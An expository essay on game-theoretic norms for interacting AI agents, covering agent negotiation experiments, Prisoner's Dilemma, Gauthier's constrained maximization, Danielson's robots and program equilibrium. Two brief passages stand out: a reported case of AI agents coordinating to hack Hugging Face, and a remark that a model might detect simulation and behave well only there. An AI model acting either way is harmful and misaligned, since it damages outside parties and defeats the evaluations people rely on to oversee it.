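# Norms for Interacting Artificial Agents: Individual Rationality or Wider Principles

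## What a norm for artificial agents is, and which problems it solves

A norm for artificial agents is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow, where some or all of the members are machines. An artificial agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless cars and language-model agents, which use a large language model to choose their actions. Norms matter when several such agents share a setting and the result for each depends on what the others do. Someone then has to decide which rules the agents should follow and why. One approach justifies a norm only by the fact that following it benefits each agent. Another appeals to something wider, such as fairness or the good of the group.

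Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a recent small-scale case. Employees in six of the AI company's offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted for about five minutes with the company's model Claude about what they like to read, and sent a Claude agent onto a trading floor to haggle with other people's agents. Anthropic then re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with other models and instructions. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 employees took part; half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to see that everyone got a book. *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, from NDTV Profit, reports that the ruthless agents did slightly better and that the cooperative ones sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that nobody went without. The ruthless agents' advantage was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to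 Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, while Loupia gives a difference of 0.12 between models.

Whether an agent should take what it can get or leave something for others is a question about norms. NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers advocate for a client and still honour a fair outcome, and that the company speaks of "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those between people before anyone understands what makes agent interactions go well. Current agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat another agent as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when the other agent is a peer with its own goals and no clear hierarchy determines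 who gives way.

### From simulated societies to cooperative AI

Research on the subject is much older than language models. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) traces it to computer simulations of the 1970s and 1980s, which combined game theory with ideas from evolution and complex systems. In the 1990s, researchers also began using such systems to solve problems in auctions, negotiation and later disaster response. Two lines of work from that decade deal directly with norms. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied "social laws", restrictions that a designer imposes on all the robots in a shared space so that they keep out of each other's way. Whereas a designer of social laws considers the whole system, the philosopher Peter Danielson began with each player's own gain. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he programmed simple players for games of conflict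 and asked whether a morally constrained player could do better, by its own standards, than an unconstrained one.

Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that researchers should study mixed-motive problems, in which interests partly conflict, as well as teams with a common goal. Dafoe and colleagues turned that concern into a research programme called cooperative AI, which aims to help individuals, whether human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They class norms as decentralized, informal institutions, alongside centralized, formal ones such as legal systems.

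### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that rank outcomes from one player's point of view, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have agreed to exchange data files, and each can send the genuine file (cooperate) or a worthless one (defect). Each starts with a payoff of 1. Sending the genuine file lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the most studied game in the field. A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

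| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore A's best reply whatever B does, and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so no player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is mutual defection, which is stable even though it leaves both agents with 1 when both could have had 2.

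Two pairs of agents can face the same material payoffs and still be playing different games, because the game depends on how each agent ranks the outcomes. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) points out that the sums of money in a Prisoner's Dilemma do not by themselves settle what a player will choose. A narrowly self-interested player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. A benevolent player most prefers mutual cooperation, and would rather be the lone cooperator than the lone defector. An artificial agent's ranking comes from its designer, its training and its instructions.

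### Two meanings of individual rationality

A norm can be "individually rational" in two senses. In the narrow sense, following the norm maximizes each agent's own payoff, given what it expects the others to do. Such a norm is self-enforcing because no agent gains by departing from it alone. Game theorists also use the phrase for a participation floor, the requirement that no agent ends up worse off than it would be without the norm.

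The file exchange shows that a norm can meet the floor without being self-enforcing. Without an arrangement, both agents defect and get 1, so the floor is 1. A rule that both send the genuine file gives each of them 2, which is above the floor, but the rule is not self-enforcing because either agent can get 3 by cheating. A rule under which A always sends the genuine file and B never does leaves A with 0, below the floor. If the agents swap those roles every day, each averages 1.5, which is above the floor but worse for both than plain cooperation. The floor bears on whether an agent has reason to join, not on whether it has reason to comply after joining, so a designer who has established only the floor cannot yet promise that the norm will hold.

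Wider principles are grounds for a norm that go beyond each agent's own payoff. Universalization means judging an action by what would happen if everyone in the same position did it. If everyone cooperates, each gets 2, and if everyone defects, each gets 1. Group welfare is the sum of the payoffs, which is 4 when both agents cooperate, 3 when one defects and 2 when both do. Fairness depends on how the parties' payoffs compare. All three principles favour cooperation here, so the game is a poor test of which to prefer. Group welfare and fairness would conflict if the lone defector got 5 instead of 3, because the largest total would then come from one agent exploiting the other.

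Another question is whose payoff counts. An artificial agent usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation that sent it, but it can evidently play a best reply to payoffs that are not quite its principal's. Dorothy Chang, an investor who arranged a chatroom meeting for her dinner guests' agents, said of such agents in a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, "They are not us and shouldn't pretend to be us." In the book market, an agent's ranking of books matched its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents did not know about their people.

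Principals also don't always notice a poor result. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an earlier marketplace, from December 2025, in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. When the same item sold once through a stronger model and once through a weaker one, the stronger model brought in $3.64 more on average, in a market with a median price of $12. The people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out. They probably could not have told whether a deal met the participation floor either, which is a reason not to leave principals to enforce that floor themselves.

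### Conventions, social norms and built-in constraints

A convention is a norm that settles a coordination problem, and each party wants to follow it if the others do. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, unlike eating or sleeping, because people could as well have settled on the left, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) observes. In the standard analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969 and Bicchieri reproduces, a regularity is a convention in a population if almost everyone conforms to it and expects almost everyone else to; if they have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; if they prefer that any one more person conform, given that almost everyone does; and if they would have had the same preference about some alternative regularity, had almost everyone followed that instead. All this must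 also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. People need no agreement to form a convention. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without speaking, and later work on populations of machines has found conventions that nobody planned.

A social norm, in Bicchieri's sense, requires something that an agent may have reason to avoid, such as sharing, returning a favour or sending the genuine file. A person prefers to follow the rule if she expects that enough others follow it (the empirical expectation) and that enough others think she ought to follow it (the normative expectation), whether or not she expects a sanction. She must also know that the rule exists and applies to the situation. Since the preference is conditional, a social norm can exist in a group that is not currently following it. The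 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that the duty to share would not arise, which makes sense only if the sharing norm still existed.

Conditionality also distinguishes social norms from other patterns of behaviour. A person brushes her teeth whatever her neighbours do, and a person with a moral rule against killing does not drop it on hearing that others have. The test is whether the person would act differently if her expectations about others changed. This test applies fairly well to machines. Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions to act, and she allows that people mostly follow norms automatically, so her account does not require conscious deliberation. An engineer can change what an agent observes of its partners' conduct, or what it learns of their approval, and see whether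 its own conduct changes. It is harder to tell whether a language model that adjusts in this way has a normative expectation or something that only works like one, but most design decisions do not depend on the answer.

A constraint built into a single machine differs from both kinds of norm. A robot whose controller caps its speed stays under the cap regardless of what other robots do or expect. Designers often use such constraints to implement a norm, but a robot can obey its constraint and still break the norm. For example, a robot with "keep right" fixed in its controller is a hazard in a building where every other robot keeps left. The house rules for Chang's chatroom included both a constraint and a norm. She limited the conversation to 30 minutes, which an organiser can enforce by closing the room, whatever the agents do. She also told the agents to share only information that their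 humans had released. That rule protects an owner only as far as the other agents follow it, so an owner who expects them to break it has reason to send an agent that shares nothing.

### Four questions to ask of a problem

Before writing a norm, a designer needs to know what kind of problem it has to solve. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Whom does the outcome affect?
2. Does anyone gain by breaking the rule while the others keep it?
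3. Do the parties agree on which outcome is best?
4. Will they meet again, or can they inspect one another?

Outcomes often affect people other than the players. According to The Indian Express, large groups of OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026 to hack the AI company Hugging Face, telling one another to "hold" or "go" to avoid interfering with each other's work. The agents coordinated well, but their arrangement affected Hugging Face, which had no part in making it. Dafoe and colleagues warn in general terms that agents can use cooperative skill to exclude others. A norm can therefore serve every player and still be one that nobody should introduce.

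The questions about breaking the rule and about the best outcome are easiest to see when two robots approach each other in a corridor. They can pass only if both keep right or both keep left. Passing is worth 1 to each, and a blockage is worth 0. This is a pure coordination problem, because neither robot gains by breaking a rule that the other keeps, and both do equally well whichever side the rule picks.

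Suppose now that the corridor is so narrow that one robot has to wait at the entrance. Going first is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1, but if both enter or both wait, each gets 0. There are two stable outcomes, A first or B first, and each robot does better in the one where it goes first. If a rule lets A go first, B's best reply is to wait, because entering would bring it 0. Without a rule, the robots could each decide at random, but neither can gain by changing its own probability only when each enters with probability 2/3. They then both enter or both wait in five meetings out of nine, and each averages 2/3. The waiting robot gets 1 under the rule, so even the robot that the rule disfavours is better off with it.

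If the same robots meet every day, they can take turns. Each then averages 1.5, and neither gains by entering out of turn, since the other will be entering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same solution from the social psychologists Thibaut and Kelley, who held that parties who prefer different outcomes do better to agree beforehand to alternate than to fight it out with threats and promises each time. Taking turns requires a record of whose turn it is. Robots that will never meet again can get the same average by following a signal both can see, such as a light that gives each direction priority half the time.

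Five irrigation controllers face a dilemma when they pump from a shared aquifer that renews itself only if the farms hold back. When all five keep to a quota, each farm earns 10 a season. Each controller that exceeds the quota earns its own farm 5 more, but lowers the water table so that all five farms lose 2. If only one controller breaks the quota, its farm earns 13 and the others earn 8 each. If all five break it, each farm earns 5, half of what it would have earned under the quota. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because a farm gains 3 by over-pumping, however many others do the same, yet all five are worse off when they all do it.

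| Kind of problem | Gain from breaking the rule alone? | Agreement on the best outcome? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | No | Yes, or the parties do not mind which | Robots that keep to one side |
| Coordination with conflicting preferences | No | No | One robot has to wait |
| Taking turns | No, while the other keeps the order | Not at any one meeting; an equal split over many | The same robots, meeting daily |
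| Dilemma | Yes | All prefer general restraint to general breach, but each would do best as the only one to break | Five controllers on one aquifer |

Future meetings and inspection matter most for the dilemma. Agents that will meet again can base their later conduct on how the other acted earlier, and agents that can read each other's programs can base their conduct on what they read. Either may remove the gain from breaking the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a hypothesis that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups because their members deal with each other repeatedly. An agent sent to make a single purchase has no such repeated dealings.

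A real case can fit more than one row. The book market had conflicting preferences, because two people may want the same book, but it also had some of the dilemma, because ruthless agents did slightly better than agents that gave way. The gap was only 0.02, so the temptation was probably weak, and this market is a poor guide to how agents behave when they gain a lot by breaking the rule.

### Mistaking a dilemma for a coordination problem

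Announcing a sensible rule can be enough to solve a coordination problem. In the wide corridor, a robot that hears "keep right" and believes the other robot will comply gets 1 by complying and 0 by breaking the rule, so this belief gives it a reason to comply. In a dilemma, an announced rule can't be expected to hold by itself, and the easiest mistake to make with these categories is to treat a dilemma as a coordination problem.

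The same procedure fails at the aquifer. Even if the five controllers are told that each will keep to its quota, a controller that serves only its own farm will over-pump, whether or not it believes the announcement. If it expects the other four to comply, it compares 10 for keeping to its quota with 13 for over-pumping, and if it expects them to over-pump, it compares 2 with 5. Over-pumping gains it 3 in both cases, so making the announcement clearer or more trusted does not reduce the gain.

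People nevertheless do keep cooperative rules. Bicchieri argues that a social norm makes this possible by turning a dilemma into a coordination game for those who follow it. When their expectations are met, norm followers rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third, and cooperating alone last. Suppose that a norm follower in the file exchange counts cheating a partner who has sent the genuine file as a loss of 2.5. Cheating is then worth 0.5 instead of 3, so the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the new game has two equilibria, and the players' expectations determine which one they reach.

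A norm follower's best choice now depends on how likely the other party is to be a norm follower too. If that probability is *p*, and norm followers cooperate while everyone else defects, cooperating brings 2*p* on average and defecting brings 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 − 0.5*p*. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when *p* exceeds 0.4. A norm follower lowers her estimate of *p* when others defect, and once it falls below that threshold she goes back to playing the original dilemma. Bicchieri finds the same pattern in laboratory experiments with repeated games of this type, where cooperation starts high and drops steeply as soon as some players defect. The pattern fits Bicchieri's account, but it would also fit players who had never held a norm and had learned that cooperating left them worse off.

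The transformation takes place in the preferences of the norm followers. The files cost the same as before, and the aquifer refills no faster. In people, upbringing and a sense that others' expectations are legitimate may bring about this change, and where these are lacking, a sanction may. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that norms backed by sanctions restore the efficient outcome. A machine has no such preferences unless a person or a training process has put them there. A designer who posts a quota for the five controllers therefore also has to supply a weight in each controller's objective for the other farms' losses, a fine of more than 3 for over-pumping, or later seasons in which the others' restraint depends on that controller's own.

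## Resting a norm on each agent's own interest

A norm that is individually rational in the narrow sense requires no goodwill. The five irrigation controllers could belong to farmers who dislike one another, and a quota would still hold if complying served each farm's own interest. Such a norm can also survive when new agents join, because a newcomer that pursues only its own payoff has the same reason to comply as everyone else.

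This ground is also neutral between the values of different principals. An agent's "own interest" need not be selfish. One agent may be buying vaccines for a charity and another trading for profit, and each principal can see that a norm serves its own aims without approving of the other's. The need for a norm doesn't depend on selfishness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals may each achieve less than if they had not done so.

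A designer can also check whether a norm has this support by calculating each agent's payoff if it complies and if it takes each other available action, assuming the rest comply. If no agent would get a higher payoff by deviating, the norm is self-enforcing. For five controllers with two actions each, the check takes five comparisons. However, it is reliable only if the payoffs are correct and the list of actions is complete. If the designer forgets that a controller can falsify its meter reading, the check won't show whether the controller would gain by doing so.

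The rule to send the genuine file fails this check in a single exchange. Self-interest can support the rule only if something about the agents or their situation makes cheating worse for an agent than complying. Repeated meetings can do this, as can a disposition that others can detect or program code that they can read.

### Meeting again

Suppose A and B exchange files repeatedly, and after each exchange they meet again with probability *d*. Both follow a rule of permanent retaliation, in which each sends genuine files until the other sends a worthless one, then sends only worthless files. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described this rule in his comments on a 1952 report of an early Prisoner's Dilemma experiment and saw that it forms an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

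If A keeps to the rule, it gets 2 at every meeting. Weighting each later meeting by the chance that it takes place, A's total is 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, which equals 2/(1 − *d*). If A cheats now, it gets 3 today and 1 at every later meeting, which comes to 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, so *d*, the chance of meeting again, must be at least 1/2. At that threshold the agents meet only twice on average, counting the present meeting.

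In general, the required chance of another round is the one-off gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheater's payoff and the payoff when everyone defects. For the irrigation controllers, the gain is 3 and the difference is 8, so the chance of another season must be at least 3/8. This assumes that after a single breach the other four over-pump in every later season, which also hurts the farms that kept to the quota.

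The calculation also assumes that B notices cheating at once. If B needs *k* meetings to notice, A collects 3 at each of them, and the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1/2. If B can detect a worthless file only after five exchanges, the threshold for *d* rises from 0.5 to about 0.87. For machines that trade thousands of times a day, slow detection may be a bigger obstacle than too few meetings.

B must also know whom to retaliate against. If an owner can delete an agent and register a new one under another name, the new agent starts with a clean record, and B's threat against the old one does not deter the owner. Some animals cooperate without recognising individuals. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, describes large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth at a "home port" but would eat the same cleaners anywhere else, so the place substitutes for recognition.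 A marketplace that admits only agents with a verified owner could serve a similar purpose.

Cooperation can also break down if both agents know which meeting will be the last. Nothing they do there can affect a later meeting, so both defect. Knowing this, neither has a reason to cooperate at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting, back to the first. An agent on a contract with a fixed expiry date faces this problem. Yet people who play long games of known length mostly behave as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the final few rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several explanations, among them that players can't reason so far back, or that each sees a slight chance that the other will reciprocate. A capable machine may not share the first limitation, so a designer who wants cooperation to last should avoid announcing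 an end date.

Permanent retaliation also lets a single accident, such as a corrupted file, end cooperation for good. Tit for tat is milder. An agent following it cooperates at the first meeting, then copies whatever its partner did last time. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit for tat scored highest. It won again in a second tournament, although all 63 entrants had seen the results of the first. Howard (1988) observes in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit for tat can never outscore the partner it is playing. It won because it scored well with many different partners.

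With the file-exchange payoffs, tit for tat also needs *d* to be at least 1/2, but its threat is less credible. Suppose A cheats once by mistake. If B copies the move, the two agents then take turns cheating, and B gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If B lets the mistake pass, it gets 2 every time. B does better by forgiving whenever *d* is above 1/2, which is the range where tit for tat was supposed to sustain cooperation, so a partner that foresees this has less reason to cooperate.

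Later tournaments have also lowered tit for tat's standing. It finished fourteenth out of fifty in one that closely followed Axelrod's format, held around the twentieth anniversary of his 1984 book. One of the two best entries played tit for tat for six rounds to work out which strategy it was facing, then switched to the best reply. The results support reciprocity as a general policy, but the best rule depends on who else is playing, and an agent that can identify its partners' strategies may do better than a simple reciprocator.

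### A disposition that others can detect

An agent sent to make a single purchase has no future dealings with the seller to protect. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interest can still lead such an agent to cooperate if others can tell how it is disposed to act. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer takes whatever action benefits it most at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even when cheating them would benefit it more, and defects against the rest.

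If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers cooperate with each other and get 2, while straightforward maximizers find no one who will cooperate with them and get 1. Gauthier thought people were only "translucent", meaning that others can often but not always judge their intentions. The case for constraint then depends on how often those judgments are right.

Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, it is fooled with probability *q*, and then gets 0 while the other gets 3. In all other cases both defect and get 1. The average payoffs are:

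- constrained maximizer: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2*rq*

Constraint pays more when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Rearranged, the condition is

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones only if successful recognition (probability *p*) is more than three times as likely as being fooled (probability *q*). For example, when *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, constrained maximizers average 1.25 and straightforward ones 1.10. With the same *p* but *q* at 0.3, constrained maximizers average 1.15 and straightforward ones 1.30.

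The required ratio is 11 when constrained agents make up a tenth of the population, and it falls towards 2 as they become more common. A constrained majority may therefore be safe from a few maximizers, but a few constrained agents among maximizers lose out unless they are very good at recognising one another. A designer who releases the first cooperative agents into a hostile market can expect them to do badly for a while.

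Suppose that B has recognised A as constrained and has already committed itself to sending the genuine file. A well-known objection is that A now has reason to abandon its disposition, because it would gain by cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem from the partner's side, questioning why anyone should expect an intention to survive once there is a benefit in ignoring it. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many readers find this unconvincing for people, who can reconsider at any time. It is easier to accept for a program that runs as written, because the designer chooses once and the program cannot reconsider. The objection applies again if the owner can change the program after others have inspected it.

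### Danielson's robots

Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, implemented Gauthier's argument in software. His robots, short programs written in Prolog, outperformed amoral competitors in a tournament of games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Each encounter was a single game with no later rounds, but every robot could examine its opponent's program and base its move on what it found. A robot had to do well against many kinds of opponent, including its own copies. Danielson also ran an evolutionary test in which successful strategies spread at the expense of the others.

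Four of the robots matter most here. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates. An unconditional defector always defects, as a straightforward maximizer would in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The conditional cooperator, a program version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any robot that will cooperate with it. The reciprocal cooperator, Danielson's own candidate, cooperates only if the other robot would both return cooperation and respond to defection by defecting.

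The last two robots act differently when each meets an unconditional cooperator. The conditional cooperator finds that its partner will cooperate, so it cooperates too. The reciprocal cooperator also checks how its partner would respond to defection. The partner would cooperate anyway, so the reciprocal cooperator gains nothing by cooperating. It defects and gets 3, while the partner gets 0.

The following table shows how each of these robots scores when it meets one robot of every kind, including a copy of itself, based on results reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

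| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both robots that cooperate selectively beat the defector, which supports Gauthier's main claim for agents that can read each other. The reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it exploits unconditional cooperators. Without them, it would score the same as the conditional cooperator.

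Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Philipps reports that Danielson answered with an argument about the whole population. Conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and defectors prey on unconditional cooperators, so conditional cooperators indirectly help defectors survive. The comparison is with a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes have nothing to eat.

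In a large population that pairs off at random, let *a* be the share of unconditional cooperators and *c* the share of conditional cooperators, with defectors making up the rest. A defector averages a payoff of 1 + 2*a* and a conditional cooperator 1 + *a* + *c*, so defectors do better whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they average 1 + 2*a* + *c* and do better than defectors in every mixture.

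Philipps did not think this settles the moral question. He argued that if the rabbits were real people, the advice would be to get rid of the careless in order to starve the profiteers. He concluded that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed. Danielson's result still holds as an account of what serves an agent's own interest. It also shows what can happen when a designer asks only that agents serve their own interest. The unconditional cooperator gets 0, less than the 1 it would get if both sides defected. In a market for machines, the unconditional cooperator might be an old agent with a simple program, or a person who assumes that the other side is honest.

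The advantage of a moral disposition also depends on the game. Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Philipps describes two farmers behind a dike in a storm. One can hold the dike alone but loses much working time, and if neither works, both are flooded. Each does best to shirk if his neighbour is willing to work and to work if his neighbour refuses, so a bully prospers. A credible threat is more useful in such a game than a credible promise, and self-interest can support a disposition that nobody would call moral.

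The robots also had a technical weakness. If two programs each decide by running the other, neither ever reaches a move. Danielson had to approximate both selective cooperators so that they could cooperate with their own copies, and even the approximations could not be paired with every possible program. In a retrospective encyclopedia entry on the field, also titled *Artificial Morality*, he wrote that in his early work he had expected ethics to solve problems considered impossible in game theory, such as cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He added that later researchers lowered that expectation.

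### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation in a single game is easier to explain if the players choose programs instead of actions. Howard described a program that avoids the endless loop by checking only whether its opponent's text is the same as its own, without trying to predict the opponent. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the idea and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz with developing it formally in 2004. In a program equilibrium, each program can read the others' code before it acts, and no owner gains by submitting a different program.

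The basic program has four lines:

1. Read the other program's text.
2. Compare it with the text of this program.
3. If the two are identical, cooperate.
4. Otherwise, defect.

Suppose the owners of A and B both submit it. A's program reads B's at line 1, finds no difference at line 2 and cooperates at line 3. B's program does the same, so each owner gets 2. Now suppose A's owner instead submits a program that always defects. B's copy finds a difference at line 2, skips to line 4 and defects, so A's owner gets 1. No other replacement does better, because any change to the text makes B's copy defect, and 1 is the most anyone can get against a defector. Each owner therefore does best to submit the original program if the other does, even though the game is played only once.

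For line 2 to work, the program must contain its own text, which seems to require the text to be longer than itself. Howard solved this by writing a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the other program's text matches the quotation and that the rest repeats it in quotation marks. He printed a working BASIC version of fewer than forty lines.

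Howard also calculated how such programs would do in a mixed population. When five copies of the matching program and five unconditional defectors all play each other once, each matching program scores 13 points and each defector scores 9. A small group of invaders cannot exploit a population of matching programs, because the matching programs defect against any unfamiliar program. Matching is therefore a strong example of a norm that survives the entry of strangers, but it does so by refusing to cooperate with them.

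Tennenholtz showed that the method extends well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, programs without loops can support any pattern of play that meets the participation floor, even in a game played only once. The floor here is the payoff a player can secure whatever the others do. Most games have many patterns that meet it, so readable code can stabilise an agreement but does not determine which one the players make. Fortnow then allowed general programs and reduced their payoffs according to the computing time they used. Gabriel Istrate has since used program equilibrium to define a universalizing norm, which rests on something other than each agent's own interest.

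### When the code differs slightly

The matching program defects over trivial differences, and Howard noted that a few extra spaces in one line are enough. If two teams independently wrote the same rule with different variable names, their agents would defect against each other and get 1 each, when both owners wanted 2. The same would happen if one owner installed a security update and the other did not. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the game, so that the rest of each program could differ. This helps with the update, but the two teams would still have to agree on the exact text of the subroutine.

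Researchers have looked for programs that respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. In one approach, the program searches, up to some limit, for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two such programs cooperate if the search limit is high enough, even though it might seem that each would wait for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of S existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. A proof of S therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. They can do so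 even if different people wrote them differently.

One variant cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. This variant exploits unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does, so better ways of reading code do not remove the problem that Gauthier and Philipps saw in Danielson's robot.

The other approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Simulation alone leads back to the endless loop, but *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple fix. With some small probability, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If that probability is 0.05, two such programs run an average of 20 nested simulations before one cooperates without simulating further. Every level above copies that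 move, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round.

An owner whose program always defects averages 1.10 against this one, well short of the 2 available from cooperation. This program cooperates with the defector one time in 20 and averages 0.95, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's original equilibria "very brittle" and prefer programs that simulate, because these respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike. That property is probably more useful for agents from different developers, since nobody can expect competing companies to submit identical files.

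Simulation also favours whoever has more computing power. Howard imagined a program on a fast computer that always has time to work out what a slower program will do, and then copies that move. The slower program does best to cooperate with it, because defecting brings defection in return. But the slower program can't predict other slow programs of a different type, so it defects against those. The fast program gets cooperation from everyone and scores highest in the population, even though the slow programs' owners are all acting in their own interest.

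Every version works only if the code that others read is the code that runs. If A's owner can show one file and run another, B cooperates and gets 0, and B's owner may never find out why. A platform that receives both programs and runs them can prevent this, if both owners trust it. It can also keep the files from the owners' rivals, which matters when an agent's code contains the highest price its principal will pay.

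A language-model agent meets these conditions only in part. Its written instructions are readable, but its choices also depend on the model's numerical weights, which nobody can read like a program. Two agents with the same model and instructions may act differently if the model's output is partly random. Another agent could run the model many times to estimate what it will do, but this fails if the model can detect a simulation and behaves well only there. The agent's owner could instead have the model write a short program that makes the final move. The other side would then need to read only that program, as long as the model could not override it.

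## Where each agent's own interest is not enough

Self-interest can sustain a norm when agents meet again, can tell how others are disposed to act, or can read one another's code. But many machines meet under none of these conditions, and even when they do, self-interest does not settle which norm they should have. Critics add that explanations based on self-interest ignore anyone outside the arrangement and misdescribe how norms work, and that a machine's interests are whatever its designer made them.

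### Two stable outcomes and no reason to prefer one

In the Hi-Lo game, two agents each pick High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both pick High, 1 if both pick Low, and 0 if they differ. Both agents do best when both pick High, but both picking Low is also a Nash equilibrium. If an agent thinks its partner will pick High with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 2*p* from High and 1 − *p* from Low, so its best reply is Low whenever *p* is below 1/3. Best-reply reasoning does not rule out such a belief.

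Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, describe a vicious circle in the game Hi-Lo, where a player has a reason to pick High only if she has a reason to expect her partner to pick it, and her partner is in the same position. Virtually all experimental subjects pick High, so people have some way out of the circle that standard game theory does not provide. Concern for the other player doesn't provide one either. Both players get the same payoff in every outcome, so an agent that gives weight to its partner's payoff faces the same numbers as before.

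An agent with no evidence might assume that its partner is equally likely to pick either option. High is then worth 1 on average and Low 0.5. Gold and Colman reject this argument because a partner who reasons the same way would certainly pick High, which contradicts the assumption of even odds. The argument therefore does not prove that rationality requires High. It may still be good enough for an engineer, since two programs that both assume even odds will both pick High.

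The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990), in *Rationality, coordination, and convention*, argues that neither a successful precedent nor common knowledge of generally accepted personal principles is enough for individually rational agents to coordinate. Her earlier article *Rationality and Salience* (1989) makes the same kind of argument about salience, the property of standing out from the alternatives. Sally and Joe, two kidnapped strangers, sit in separate cells. Each has to press one of four coloured buttons, and they go free only if they press the same colour. Beforehand, both hear a radio report about a party at which everything is red, so red stands out, and both know it. Sally should press red if Joe will, but when she tries to work out what he will do, she finds that he is trying to work out what she will do. Precedent has the same problem, because having both pressed red last time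 gives each of them a reason to press it again only if they already expect the other to do so.

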